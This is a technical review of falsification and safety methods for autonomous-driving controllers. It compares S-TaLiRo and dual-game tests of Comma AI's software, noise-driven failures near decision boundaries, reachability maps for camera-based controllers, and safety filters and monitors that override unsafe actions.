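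S-TaLiRo falsified Comma AI's software in 68 percent of runs. In 51 percent of runs, the violation began in the invariant set, so another controller could have avoided it. The remaining quarter of the violations began outside that set. Some of these may also have been avoidable, because the computed invariant set and the computed D are both smaller than the true ones and leave a gap between them. For the proportional and proportional-integral controllers, S-TaLiRo found violations in 93 to 97 percent of runs, and avoidable violations in 88 to 93 percent.

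The black-box tool found many avoidable failures without using the invariant set, but the set was still needed to tell which ones were avoidable.

When S-TaLiRo was given starting states on the boundary, it falsified Comma AI's software in 58 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for the ellipsoid rule and dual game and 56 percent for a lead car that settles at 20 m/s. The dual game falsified all the other controllers in 100 percent of cases, while S-TaLiRo's rates ranged from 69 to 100 percent and were lower on most of them.

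In a last comparison, both methods found a violation from all 111 starts inside D, S-TaLiRo in 43 seconds and the dual game in 170. Chou and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their choice of disturbances, which were sure to cause a violation eventually but not necessarily quickly. Only the dual game guarantees a violation from these starts, but with just three state variables, random search was enough to find one each time.

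### Overriding an unsafe controller

The invariant set can also prevent the violations that it helps to find. A supervisor checks each action before it reaches the vehicle, and lets it through only if it belongs to

P(x) = every action u such that f(x, u, w) is in the invariant set for every w.

Otherwise, the supervisor replaces it with an action from P(x), which is never empty inside the invariant set.

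If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34 metres behind a lead car travelling at 18 m/s, the gap is shrinking by 2 metres per second. To maintain the 1.7-second time gap, the car must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more (2 divided by 1.7). The supervisor allows any braking at least that strong and overrides anything weaker. If the lead car is travelling at 15 m/s instead, the supervisor allows only full comfortable braking.

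The cruise-control model and this form of supervision come from *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control* by Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016). Their supervisor chooses the safe action that changes the car's motion least. They applied it to a proportional controller that broke both the force limits and the time-gap rule when unsupervised. The supervisor took over during the critical phase, kept the car safe and then returned control.

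Chou and colleagues applied the same idea to Comma AI's software. In their example runs, the car left the lane when the software drove alone but stayed inside it under supervision. This confirms that the violation was avoidable in the model, because the supervised software stayed safe from the same start. However, the supervisor knew the exact state, which a supervisor relying on noisy sensors would not.

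Whether a violation counts as avoidable also depends on the limits placed on the lead car. Here it never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², although the study's table puts the physical limit for a car at about 7.9 m/s². In one boundary start, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34 metres behind a lead car travelling at 15 m/s. If the lead car could brake at 7.9 m/s², it would stop within about 14 metres. The car behind would then have 48 metres in which to stop, but it needs about 65 with comfortable braking, so a crash would be unavoidable. Nilsson and colleagues likewise found that the set of safe starts became smaller when they allowed the lead car to brake at up to 3 m/s² and to drive and accelerate faster.

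### How far the failure rates apply to real cars

The cruise-control model treats the car as a single mass on a straight line, and the lane-keeping model holds only for small angles at a fixed speed. The cruise-control model has some independent support. Nilsson and colleagues tested their 2016 cruise controllers in CarSim, a commercial simulator whose vehicle model has more than 30 state variables, and the speeds and gaps closely matched those of the simple model. They also ran the controllers on radio-controlled cars. Neither experiment repeated the 2018 tests, and the 2016 controllers ignored measurement delays and sensor noise.

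Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the nine controllers for each task were demonstrations that had not been properly tuned, so the rates do not show that predictive control is safer than proportional control in general.

Comma AI's software produces gas, brake and steering commands between fixed limits. The study converted these commands into forces and steering angles for an average mid-sized car. The interface cut off any braking beyond the comfort limits, so the software could not make an emergency stop. The steering software also requires the shape of the next 50 metres of road as input, so the tester had to fix that stretch in advance and could add curvature only at its far end.

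The study also changed one equation in the software's vehicle model to suit the interface. With the original equation, the car left the lane in every test under the ellipsoid rule and dual game. With the changed one, it left the lane in 0.6 percent of interior tests and 3.8 percent of boundary tests. Because one equation made such a large difference, the lane-keeping rates are weak evidence of how the software would have steered a real car.

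The tested code is also long out of date. Comma AI had replaced its proportional-integral steering controller with a predictive one before the study appeared. The later release *openpilot 0.10* replaced predictive control with a neural network trained using a learned world model, both for steering and for speed control in one of its two driving modes. By *openpilot 0.11*, the network was trained in a learned simulator, and its speed control existed alongside a separate cruise-control policy.

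## Simulations with noisy sensing: what failed, and how hard it was to find

In 2021, Yang and Ozay put sensor noise back into the tests. They ran their query-based search on six examples. In five of them the controller receives noisy numbers, and in the remaining one a camera image. The search found a violation in all five numerical examples, but sensor noise contributes much more to some of these violations than to others. (Figures without a named source are again calculated from the published parameters.)

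### Wavering at a decision boundary

The first example is the swerving vehicle, whose observed horizontal position can be wrong by up to 1. Yang and Ozay tested four controllers on it. The first is the familiar rule that switches direction at an observed position of 10. The second steers left when the observed height is greater than the observed horizontal position. The third, as printed, is the same as the first, probably because of a misprint. Its formula has an extra condition, but this applies only at observed positions of 7.5 or less, where the controller would steer left anyway. The fourth is a neural network.

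The search found failing runs of 14 or 15 steps for all four controllers. These failures reveal little about the controllers, because the hand calculation showed that with this much noise, no static controller is safe from every permitted start.

Yang and Ozay observe that such violations usually occur near the controller's decision boundary, where a small change in the observation makes the controller switch to a very different action. The runs worked out earlier for the first rule are typical: alternating errors keep the vehicle wavering along the boundary until it enters D.

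The second rule can also fail when the controller steers the same way at every step. Suppose the vehicle starts at (17.9, 17) and the sensor always reads 1 too low horizontally. The observed position is 16.9, less than the height of 17, so the controller steers left. With a steady disturbance of 0.2 to the right, the vehicle moves 1 left and 1 down at each step, so the observed position stays below the height and the controller keeps steering left. After fourteen steps the vehicle is at (3.9, 3), on the top edge of the obstacle. A badly calibrated sensor could produce this error, whereas the first rule fails only if the error keeps changing sign. With exact sensing, both rules steer the vehicle past the obstacle from every permitted start.

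### Why going round an obstacle forces a jump

Making the controller change its action gradually does not remove the decision boundary. Sontag (1999), in *Stability and Stabilization*, explains why with the example of a dog that has to reach a cat on the far side of a rectangular obstacle. If the dog picks its direction from its current position alone, its choice must jump from left to right at some position.

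The mathematical reason is a theorem by Milnor about continuous-time motion that settles at a resting point. It implies that, under a continuous rule, the set of starting points that lead there cannot have a hole. If all the points on a loop around the obstacle moved to the cat under such a rule, the loop would stay unbroken and eventually lie close to the cat, where it could shrink to a point. The loop would then have come off the obstacle without crossing it, which is impossible in a plane.

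The swerving vehicle moves in steps and never comes to rest, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but a simpler argument gives the same result. With no disturbance and exact sensing, a vehicle that starts at height 17 is level with the top of the obstacle after fourteen steps. If it starts at x₁ = 0, it can get no further right than 16.8 by then and must pass on the left, while from x₁ = 20 it can get no further left than 3.2 and must pass on the right. If the final position varies continuously with the start, some start in between ends at x₁ = 10, on the obstacle. Every continuous controller therefore crashes from some permitted start, even with perfect sensors. This includes neural networks with continuous output, although the dangerous starts may form a very narrow band if the output changes steeply.

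A rule that jumps avoids this problem but is vulnerable to noise. In continuous time, a switching rule without memory is sensitive to arbitrarily small noise, as *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (2025) notes for a robot that switches between two steering methods. Moving in steps gives some protection. Sontag describes a result showing that a controller can tolerate small observation errors if it samples slowly enough that the errors don't cause chattering but fast enough to keep the system stable. For example, with the first rule, the swerving vehicle survives any errors of up to 0.5. If it decided twice as often and moved half as far each time, errors just above 0.25 could make it crash.

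The usual remedy is hysteresis, in which the controller keeps its current choice until the evidence against that choice exceeds a margin. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2019) uses hysteresis to switch between avoiding an obstacle and heading for a target without chattering. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) claims that a controller of this kind has some inherent robustness to perturbations.

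For the swerving vehicle, a margin of 1 is enough. The controller still uses 10 as the threshold for its first choice, then changes from left to right only if the observed position exceeds 11, and from right to left only if it drops below 9. A vehicle that first steers left started at 11 or less, so after one step it is at 10 or less and its observed position cannot exceed 11. It therefore keeps going left and clears the obstacle. The query-based search cannot reliably test this controller or the earlier one with one bit of memory.

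### A linear controller and a well-timed push

The second example has a continuous controller and no obstacle between the start and the goal. The controller must keep two state variables, which both start within 0.15 of zero, out of the rectangle [1, 2] × [−0.5, 0.5]. Without control, the state grows by about 15 percent per step in one direction. The controller is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design whose action is a weighted sum of the observations. Here the action is −(y₁ + y₂), limited to the range −1.5 to 1.5.

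Under this controller, the state spirals back towards zero. Each turn takes about 31 steps and shrinks the oscillation to 44 percent of its previous size. This damping is weak enough that small pushes in time with the oscillation build up. Yang and Ozay's search found a violation after 115 steps, nearly four turns, with disturbance and sensor noise that both follow a periodic pattern.

Neither the sensor noise nor the disturbance could have caused the violation alone. With ideal timing, sensor noise of up to 0.1 in each variable can raise the first variable to about 0.98, just short of the unsafe set. The disturbance alone can raise it to about 0.23. Together they can raise it to about 1.2, but the build-up takes roughly 60 steps, and independent random errors mostly cancel out over that many steps.

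The search reached the initial set only after splitting the control set. Moving the control from one extreme to the other can shift the second variable by 0.59 in one step, while the states compatible with one observation differ by only 0.2 in that variable. The noise therefore can't make every control action dangerous at once unless the target set is already fairly wide. However, the controller uses only a small part of the control range. Near the start, its action never exceeds 0.5, so a narrower piece of the range is enough.

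### A converter that fails away from its switching surface

The third plant is a buck converter, a circuit that lowers a voltage by switching rapidly on and off. Its state is a current and a voltage. The controller chooses between two on-off patterns and has to bring the voltage from near zero to 25 volts without entering the unsafe set, where the voltage is between 28 and 30 volts and the current is between 30 and 50.

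The controller uses pattern 1 until the observed current passes a threshold, then changes to pattern 2. The threshold rises from 43 at zero volts to about 57 at 23.5 volts, and is 54 above that. In ten runs with random noise and disturbance, the state rose to this switching surface, chattered along it, and then settled near 25 volts. Yang and Ozay note that this chattering makes verification difficult, because tools that enclose every possible state in a set work poorly at such surfaces.

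The search found a violation after 132 steps. Unlike the run in the first example, this run tends to avoid the surface where the controller switches.

The likely reason is visible in the model's numbers. Once the converter has settled, its current is about 50, and a steady disturbance of 0.2 volts per step then raises the voltage from 25 to 28 within 20 steps. Even with the largest sensor error, the observed current stays below 54, so the controller never switches from pattern 1 to pattern 2, which would have cut the current and kept the voltage below 26. This failure can occur without any sensor error because of a weakness in the control rule, which ignores how far the voltage rises above 23.5 volts.

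### Two cars that both claim priority

In the fourth example, two identical cars approach a crossing from 40 to 50 metres away without communicating. Each runs the same hybrid predictive controller, whose plans include yes-or-no choices, such as which car goes first. The controller gives priority to the car that could cross sooner and slows the other down. A run counts as unsafe if both cars are within 2 metres of the centre and travelling at 5 m/s or more.

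Yang and Ozay saw no violation in dozens of simulations with random noise. The search found one that lasts 27 steps, or 5.4 seconds. The cars have the same position and speed throughout, but each car estimates that it is ahead of the other, so both accelerate and collide.

If each car keeps estimating that it is the nearer one, the conflict can last all the way to the centre, so the errors do not have to alternate here. Random errors that change at every step are less likely to sustain the conflict, because the cars are no longer level once one yields. The weakness is that the cars rely on two separate estimates to break a tie, which a single message between them could resolve.

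### Braking safely and missing the deadline

The remaining numerical example, the sixth in the paper, returns to the obstacle, but the vehicle can now brake and has to get past on either side within a set number of steps. Its predictive controller can always avoid a crash by stopping, so the search works backwards from a missed deadline.

In the resulting run, which lasts 50 steps, the vehicle wavers in the middle for the first half. By then it is too close to the obstacle to go round it in time, so the controller brakes and the deadline passes. The distances explain the outcome. From (10, 17) the vehicle has to move 7 sideways, and at 0.25 per step this takes at least 28 steps. If it spends 25 steps wavering, the other 25 take it only 6.25 to the side. (The paper prints the horizontal control range as [−1, −1], which must mean [−1, 1].)

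Wavering is easy to cause on this plant because the sensor error can be four times the vehicle's largest sideways move. This run would have passed a test that checked only for collisions.

### Run times and the comparison with S-TaLiRo

Yang and Ozay ran their experiments on a 1.80 GHz machine with 16 GB of memory. They also tried S-TaLiRo, the black-box tool from the 2018 study, on these five examples. S-TaLiRo looks for the run with the lowest robustness, a number that measures how far a run is from violating the requirement and is negative if the run violates it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a speed limit of 120. A run that peaks at 119.6 has a robustness of about 0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 has about −0.2.

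| Controller | Steps in violation | Search time | S-TaLiRo iterations | S-TaLiRo time | Lowest robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving, first rule | 15 | 24 s | 10,000 | 70 min | 5.1 |
| Swerving, second rule | 15 | 23 s | 10,000 | 18 min | −0.003 |
| Swerving, third rule | 15 | 22 s | 10,000 | 51 min | 5.2 |
| Swerving, neural network | 14 | 21 s | 1,000 | 96 min | 0.11 |
| Linear controller | 115 | 69 min | 100,000 | 5.3 h | 0.8 |
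| Voltage converter | 132 | 5 min | 10,000 | 2.8 h | 4.1 |
| Two cars | 27 | 29 min | 50 | 12.8 h | 29.4 |
| Braking and deadline | 50 | 4 min | 100 | 12.2 h | 0.75 |

The search times combine the backward and forward parts. S-TaLiRo found a violation only for the second swerving rule. (The paper's table labels the last number r, but the sentence that explains its sign misprints it as t, the symbol for time.)

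S-TaLiRo made little progress in some cases, if its robustness values measure ordinary distance from the unsafe set. Under the first swerving rule, a vehicle that starts at (10, 17) and steers steadily left passes within about 5.0 of the obstacle when a steady disturbance of 0.2 pushes it right. S-TaLiRo's best run came within 5.1, so it gained nothing from the sensor noise. With the linear controller, runs can start as close as 0.85 to the unsafe set, and the best of 100,000 attempts came within 0.8. S-TaLiRo's one success was against the only one of these rules that a steady sensor error can defeat, which may be why it found that failure.

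Yang and Ozay acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because S-TaLiRo works without a plant model and so solves a harder problem. They include it to show that the violations are hard to find and that a plant model is worth using when available. The budgets also differ widely. One iteration took about 15 minutes for the two cars and 7 minutes for the deadline example, because the predictive controller is slow to simulate. Fifty or a hundred attempts are too few to judge a search method.

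The paper also does not report how Yang and Ozay represented the noise and disturbance in S-TaLiRo. Falsification tools often reduce an input signal to a few control points and interpolate between them. If Yang and Ozay did this, the tool may have been unable to produce an error that changes sign at every step. If they used a separate value at each step, the tool had to choose 62 numbers for a fifteen-step swerving run and 347 for the linear controller. Either approach would put S-TaLiRo at a disadvantage.

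### Randomly generated test problems

To test the search on more than a few chosen examples, Yang and Ozay generated 18 problems at random. In each, a hybrid predictive controller must steer the plant past several rectangular obstacles to a target, using noisy readings of the state. The two-dimensional plants move directly as the controller commands, apart from a small model error. In the six-dimensional plants, the controller sets the acceleration in three directions. The ten-dimensional plants add four state variables that the controller cannot influence.

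The search counts as successful only if its violation starts in the required initial set.

| State variables | Problems | Successful searches | Violations in random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 4 of 110 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 of 50 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 20 |

In the seven unsuccessful cases, the search still produced a violation, but from a start outside the initial set.

As a further check, shown in the last column, Yang and Ozay ran ten simulations per problem, with random noise and disturbance, from the start their search had found. Only 6 of the 180 runs ended in a violation (summed from their table), and 15 of the 18 starts produced none. They conclude that the scenarios, including those from outside the initial set, are not trivial.

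Ten runs are weak evidence about any one start, though. If a start fails with probability p, all ten runs pass with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.26. Ten clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 percent would take 299 clean runs. Even a start that fails one time in five, which is hardly a hidden flaw, would pass all ten runs about 11 percent of the time.

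The rate of 6 in 180 is not an estimate of how often these controllers fail in use. The search picked the starts because they were dangerous, which pushes the rate up. The random errors followed a distribution that Yang and Ozay chose, which may not match a real sensor's. An estimate for a real system would need starts and errors drawn as they occur in use.

The search took between 5 and 47 minutes per problem. The ten random simulations took 6 to 93 times as long, up to 22 hours, because the controller solves a difficult optimisation problem at every step. Querying the controller also took up a considerable part of the search time. The search can therefore take less time than a few simulations when the controller is slow, but this advantage would shrink with a faster controller.

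The zonotope version succeeded in five of the seven larger problems, so size alone did not make the method fail. But Yang and Ozay designed these simple plants themselves, and two ten-dimensional cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Results on plants chosen by other people would be better evidence.

### Where black-box tools stand now

Developers of falsification tools share a set of such plants. In the falsification category of the annual ARCH-COMP competition (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems), each tool gets ten attempts at each requirement, normally with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. S-TaLiRo takes part through a Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo, and two other entrants build on the original.

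Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, present results from eight tools and decline to name a winner. None of the tools found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser, a benchmark taken from Yaghoubi and Fainekos's gray-box paper. But FReaK, one of the previous year's strongest tools, did not enter.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list the best results from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). FReaK was the best tool on 20 of the 21 requirements listed. It found a violation of the steam condenser requirement in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK learns a linear model of the complete system from simulations, computes which states the model can reach, and solves for the run that comes closest to a violation. This resembles Yang and Ozay's use of set calculations, except that FReaK has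 to learn its model and does not separate the plant from the controller.

Many of the benchmarks are easy. Uniform random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts on 12 of the 21 requirements and failed in all ten on only six. A high success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for random sampling.

The newest approach uses a large language model to generate test inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the model the names of the inputs and outputs, the requirement and the results of earlier simulations. Their tool matched or beat the best 2025 entrant on 14 of the 21 requirements, although it was limited to 100 simulations per attempt. On six requirements, the first simulation of every attempt found a violation. One of these six is that a car must not exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds, which none of 15,000 random simulations had violated. The language model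 could infer from the names that full throttle and no brake would violate this requirement. The benchmarks may also have been in its training data, since some have been public for over a decade. The tool found no violations of four requirements, including the steam condenser's.

GLLMPro, a language-model tool that entered the 2026 competition, shows the same contrast under slightly different input rules. It found a violation of the speed requirement with its first simulation in all ten attempts, while Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded in five of its attempts and needed about 1,130 simulations on average. But for a requirement on how long the car stays in fourth gear, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 48.

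Black-box tools have clearly improved since the 2021 comparison, so S-TaLiRo's failures there are poor evidence of what they can find today. The competition does not settle the question either, because its tools choose throttle and brake settings, reference values or starting angles, and none of the benchmarks described in the 2026 report lets them choose a sensor's error.

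## Simulations with camera images

In the remaining example of Yang and Ozay, the controller receives a picture instead of a few noisy numbers. A car approaches a parked truck and has to pass it on either side without slowing down. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, renders the view from the car as a small image of 3,072 numbers, and a neural network turns each image directly into a steering command. Yang and Ozay trained the network to imitate a predictive controller, using images paired with the commands that this controller gave. (Figures without a named source are again calculated from the published parameters.)

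### Steering past a parked truck

The state consists of the car's sideways position x₁ and its position along the road x₂:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.1u(t) + 0.1w₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + 1.5 + 0.1w₂(t)

The steering command u ranges from −1.8 to 1.8, and each disturbance from −0.1 to 0.1. (The paper lists three disturbance ranges, but the model has only two disturbances.) The truck fills the rectangle [−1.5, 1.5] × [0, 5], and the car starts in [−2, 2] × [−30, −29].

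The search shifts the position at which the camera takes the image, here by up to 0.17 sideways and 0.05 along the road. Proposition 5 needs limits on image noise and on how fast images change. Yang and Ozay state neither limit, so the size of the shifts is an assumption.

The search took about 41 seconds and found a collision after 28 steps. In a typical run with random errors, the car passed the truck. (The 28 steps are hard to reconcile with the printed model. At 1.5 per step, the car reaches the truck after 20 steps and has passed it after 24, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

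This happens because the network learned from demonstrations by the predictive controller, which passes the truck on whichever side is easier. The network's output changes continuously, so it cannot copy the jump between left and right. It interpolates between the two kinds of demonstration instead, and its output changes steeply in the middle. There, a small shift in the camera's position can switch the command from left to right. Somewhere in between, the command is close to zero and the car drives straight on. The network therefore probably crashes from some starting point even with exact images, like the continuous controllers of the swerving vehicle.

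The size of the permitted shift matters as much as the network. Full steering moves the car 0.18 sideways in one step, and the disturbance can reduce this by 0.01 to 0.17, which equals the largest permitted sideways shift. In the first swerving example the corresponding quantities were also equal (1.2 − 0.2 = 1), and every static controller failed. The same argument applies here. D extends 12 units in front of the truck, and from its tip the search can in principle take the twelve backward steps to the initial set whatever the network outputs. Even if the network worked out the camera's position perfectly from every image, the car would crash from some permitted start. The example shows, for one network and one scene, that the search works on a system with a camera and a neural network, but it does not show that this network is worse than another.

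### Mapping all the starts that fail

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) look for the states from which a camera-based controller fails on the images it would ordinarily receive, with no adversary involved.

Their first test system is a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network called TaxiNet looks at images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A simple rule then sets the rate of turn:

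u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ)

The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to failure, here 10 − |p|, which is negative once the aircraft has left the runway. The value V(x) is the smallest l that occurs during a run from x, so the run fails if V(x) is zero or less. In discrete steps, V follows from a backward calculation:

Vₖ(x) = the smaller of l(x) and Vₖ₊₁(x′),

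where x′ is the state that follows x under the controller's command. An aircraft 3 metres from the edge whose next state has the value −0.5 also gets −0.5, because it is still on the runway but will leave it.

Chakraborty and Bansal solve the continuous-time version, a Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)), l(x) − V } = 0

π(x) is the command that the controller gives for the image taken at x. There is no formula for π, but a numerical solution on a grid needs its value only at the grid points. The simulator renders one image per grid point, and the calculation reuses the resulting commands for every run that passes nearby. The states where V is at or below zero form the backward reachable tube, which corresponds to the closed-loop sets Bₖ that Yang and Ozay avoid computing.

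The second test system is a wheeled indoor robot. A network picks the next waypoint from a camera image, and a conventional planner steers the robot towards that waypoint.

| | Taxiing aircraft | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 | 5 |
| Colour image, in pixels | 360 × 200 | 224 × 224 |
| Grid points, with one image each | 1.03 million | 24 million |
| Time for the whole analysis | 6.5 hours | 6.5 days |
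| Estimated time to simulate a run from every grid point | 67.5 days | about 11,000 days |

### What the maps revealed

To separate poor perception from poor control, Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the aircraft's tube for the same steering rule with perfect estimates. Even then, the rule fails from some states. For example, an aircraft 9 metres from the centreline and heading 20 degrees outwards leaves the runway in under a second, but would stay on it if it turned twice as fast. This tube therefore differs from D, but it serves the same purpose as the perfect classifier in the framework of Dreossi and colleagues.

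The additional failures were mostly near the edges of the runway, where an outward-facing camera captures little of it. They were more common to the right of the centreline because the camera on the right wing has a narrower view of the runway from that side.

In one group of failures, TaxiNet mistook a painted side marking for the centreline about 110 metres along the runway in the morning, and the aircraft steered off the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. When they blended the daylight marking into the night image, the error in the estimated position grew as the marking became brighter. Further along the runway, darkness hid the centreline, and the aircraft ran off the runway from a starting point that was safe by day.

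The indoor robot hit table corners and chair legs, tried to drive through gaps too narrow for it, and ran into a glass door through which the floor was visible. It also drove into a plain wall. Giving that wall the colour of another wall corrected the predicted waypoint.

Chakraborty and Bansal needed 145 random simulations on average to hit the runway marking failure once, which they present as a sign that random testing struggles to find it. At their figure of 6 seconds per simulation, however, that takes about 15 minutes, far less than the 6.5 hours for the map. The map's main advantage is its coverage, which lets engineers see where a failure region begins and ends and how it changes between day and night.

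### The map and the search compared

Both methods need the plant's equations, a simulator that can place the camera at any state, and a controller that reacts only to the current image and state. The map also works for nonlinear plants, whereas Yang and Ozay's implementation needs a linear or affine plant.

In the two case studies, the map includes neither disturbance nor sensor error. The controller always receives the correct image for the true state, so every failure comes from how the system handles ordinary images. This makes the failures easier to believe than a collision that depends on a chosen sequence of shifts. However, the map can miss starting states from which the controller is safe with exact images but fails under small errors.

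If a state lies outside the tube, that is some evidence that it is safe under the simulated conditions, which an unsuccessful search never provides. However, the grid could miss a narrow band of failures, like the one in which the network steers the truck straight ahead. For the aircraft, neighbouring grid points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway, 1.5 metres apart along it and 0.56 degrees apart in heading.

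Adding state variables also affects the two methods differently. A fourth variable with 101 grid values would multiply the number of images needed for the aircraft by 101 and extend the 6.5 hours to about 27 days. Yang and Ozay's search needs roughly one image per step of the scenario regardless of the number of state variables, but each added variable makes its set calculations harder.

### A failure monitor for the aircraft

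A map of failures also provides training data. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) used failures of the taxiing aircraft to train a monitor that flags dangerous images during operation. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) extended this work to five runways, three times of day, and clear or overcast skies.

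A grid over all these conditions would need many more images. Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a neural network to approximate V, penalizing it wherever its output violated the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. This took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 19 for a grid, a modest saving at this size. The resulting map is a learned approximation, although on the runway from the 2022 study it showed the same kinds of failure as the grid.

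Chakraborty and colleagues then used the map to label 240,000 images automatically. An image was labelled dangerous if an aircraft starting from the camera's position would leave the runway. They trained an image classifier on labelled images of three runways in the morning and at night. They then used conformal prediction on 40,000 further images to set the classifier's alarm threshold so that it would catch at least 99.5% of dangerous images of the same kind.

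The classifier was tested on evening images, including some from two new runways. On average it caught 99.2% of the dangerous images and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, it caught 99.9% of the dangerous images but classified only about 71% of all images correctly, and nearly all its mistakes were false alarms. The 99.5% guarantee did not apply to these tests, because evening images and new runways differ from the calibration images. Recalibrating with images from the test conditions raised the average catch rate to 99.5% and lowered the accuracy to 87.3%.

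Chakraborty and colleagues also compared the map's labels with labels based on TaxiNet's estimation error. The aircraft recovered in some states with a large error and ran off the runway in others with a small one. No error threshold they tried separated the states where it recovered from those where it ran off.

### Slowing down and retraining

When the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback controller takes over. In one version, the aircraft uses a noisy position signal, such as GPS, in place of TaxiNet's estimates. In the other, it keeps steering and slows by 0.01 metres per second for every flagged image. The second version reduced the unsafe share of the mapped states from 25.75% to 14.83%.

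The braking is so gentle that, at the reported 25 images per second, the aircraft needs 20 seconds of continuous alarms and 50 metres of runway to stop. Chakraborty and colleagues computed their original maps for runs of 10 seconds. If the new map used the same limit, some starts may count as safe only because the slower aircraft did not reach the edge before the time ran out.

Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet. They labelled images from the unsafe regions of one runway with the true position and heading, and mixed them with the original training data so that the network would not lose what it had already learned. They repeated the new images often enough to influence the network. One round of retraining shrank the unsafe region by 20%. On another runway, the estimation error fell by 10% over 125 runs.

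However, the new network performed worse than the old one in some areas, and it still failed where a second runway merged from the right, a situation absent from the added images. Chakraborty and colleagues found these weaknesses because they computed a new map after retraining instead of replaying the old failures. They also computed a new map for the slowing fallback, but neither search for failures included an adversary. The monitor would be an obvious target for an adversary who could shift the camera image, because its mistakes cluster along the border between safe and unsafe states, where nearly identical images have different outcomes.

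### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A monitor decides whether to trust an image at all. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, keep using the perception system but allow for its errors. Their method has two steps:

1. Given an observation y, find the set of states that could have produced it.
2. Pick the riskiest state in that set that is still in the controlled invariant set R, and let the controller act as if this were the true state.

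The set in the first step contains the states compatible with y. A tester uses this set in Yang and Ozay's search. Miao and colleagues estimate the set with a Bayesian neural network. The network's weights are random, so repeated queries give a spread of possible states. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of true states and observations from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

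Their safety theorem assumes that the true state always lies in the estimated set, that the controller is safe with perfect perception, and that any action that keeps a riskier state in R also keeps every less risky state in R. In the proof, the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one, so the controller's action, which keeps the chosen state in R, also keeps the true state in R.

The third assumption is suitable for the distance to a car ahead, because braking hard enough for a short gap is also hard enough for a longer one. It does not suit a choice between left and right, such as the one in the six-state toy system, where states 3 and 4 need opposite actions and neither can count as riskier. Lane keeping has the same difficulty, because cars near the left and right edges can be equally far from the centre but need opposite steering. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind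 of confusion that causes wavering at a decision boundary.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on a car that follows another along a lane. Two published networks detected the car ahead and the lane markings, and a depth camera measured distance. Three lane shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering rules gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the networks only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. In those 33, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

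The result varied strongly with the steering rule:

| Steering rule | Unsafe scenarios | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the twelve remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the estimated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, a 50-step run would avoid them all only about 1% of the time, so the theorem can hardly explain the 33 successes. More likely, the car usually survives a few misses and, judging from the table, some steering rules may tolerate them better than others.

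Miao and colleagues chose the five kinds of bad weather by hand as extreme conditions, and they describe automatic search for dangerous conditions as future work. The corrected system therefore faced the same scenarios as the uncorrected one, without a new search for its own weak points. The query-based search, as it stands, could not reliably test the corrected system, because the random weights may produce a different result for the same observation in a later run.

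### A safety filter for attacked images

GUARDIAN, by contrast, assumes an attacker from the outset. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, consider someone who can change every value in the sensor reading by up to a limit ε. Their filter sits between the controller and the plant, like the supervisor in the 2018 study, but it does not need the exact state. At each step it does the following:

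1. A neural-network verification tool calculates bounds on every estimate that the network could give for readings within ε of the received one.
2. The filter widens these bounds by the estimator's largest normal error. The resulting box contains the true state.
3. If the controller's action is safe for every state in the box and every permitted disturbance, the filter lets it through.
4. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action whose worst case over the box is best.

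A precomputed Hamilton–Jacobi value function determines which actions are safe. Unlike the value function for the failure maps, it treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents, so it describes the controlled invariant set R rather than the behaviour of one particular controller.

Rober and colleagues prove that the true state never leaves R if it starts there and two conditions hold. First, near the edge of R, steering in one direction must be safe for all neighbouring states. Second, the box must be small enough that all its endangered states share such a direction. The filter must check the second condition at run time because an attack's effect on the estimate varies from image to image. The proof covers plants with a single control input.

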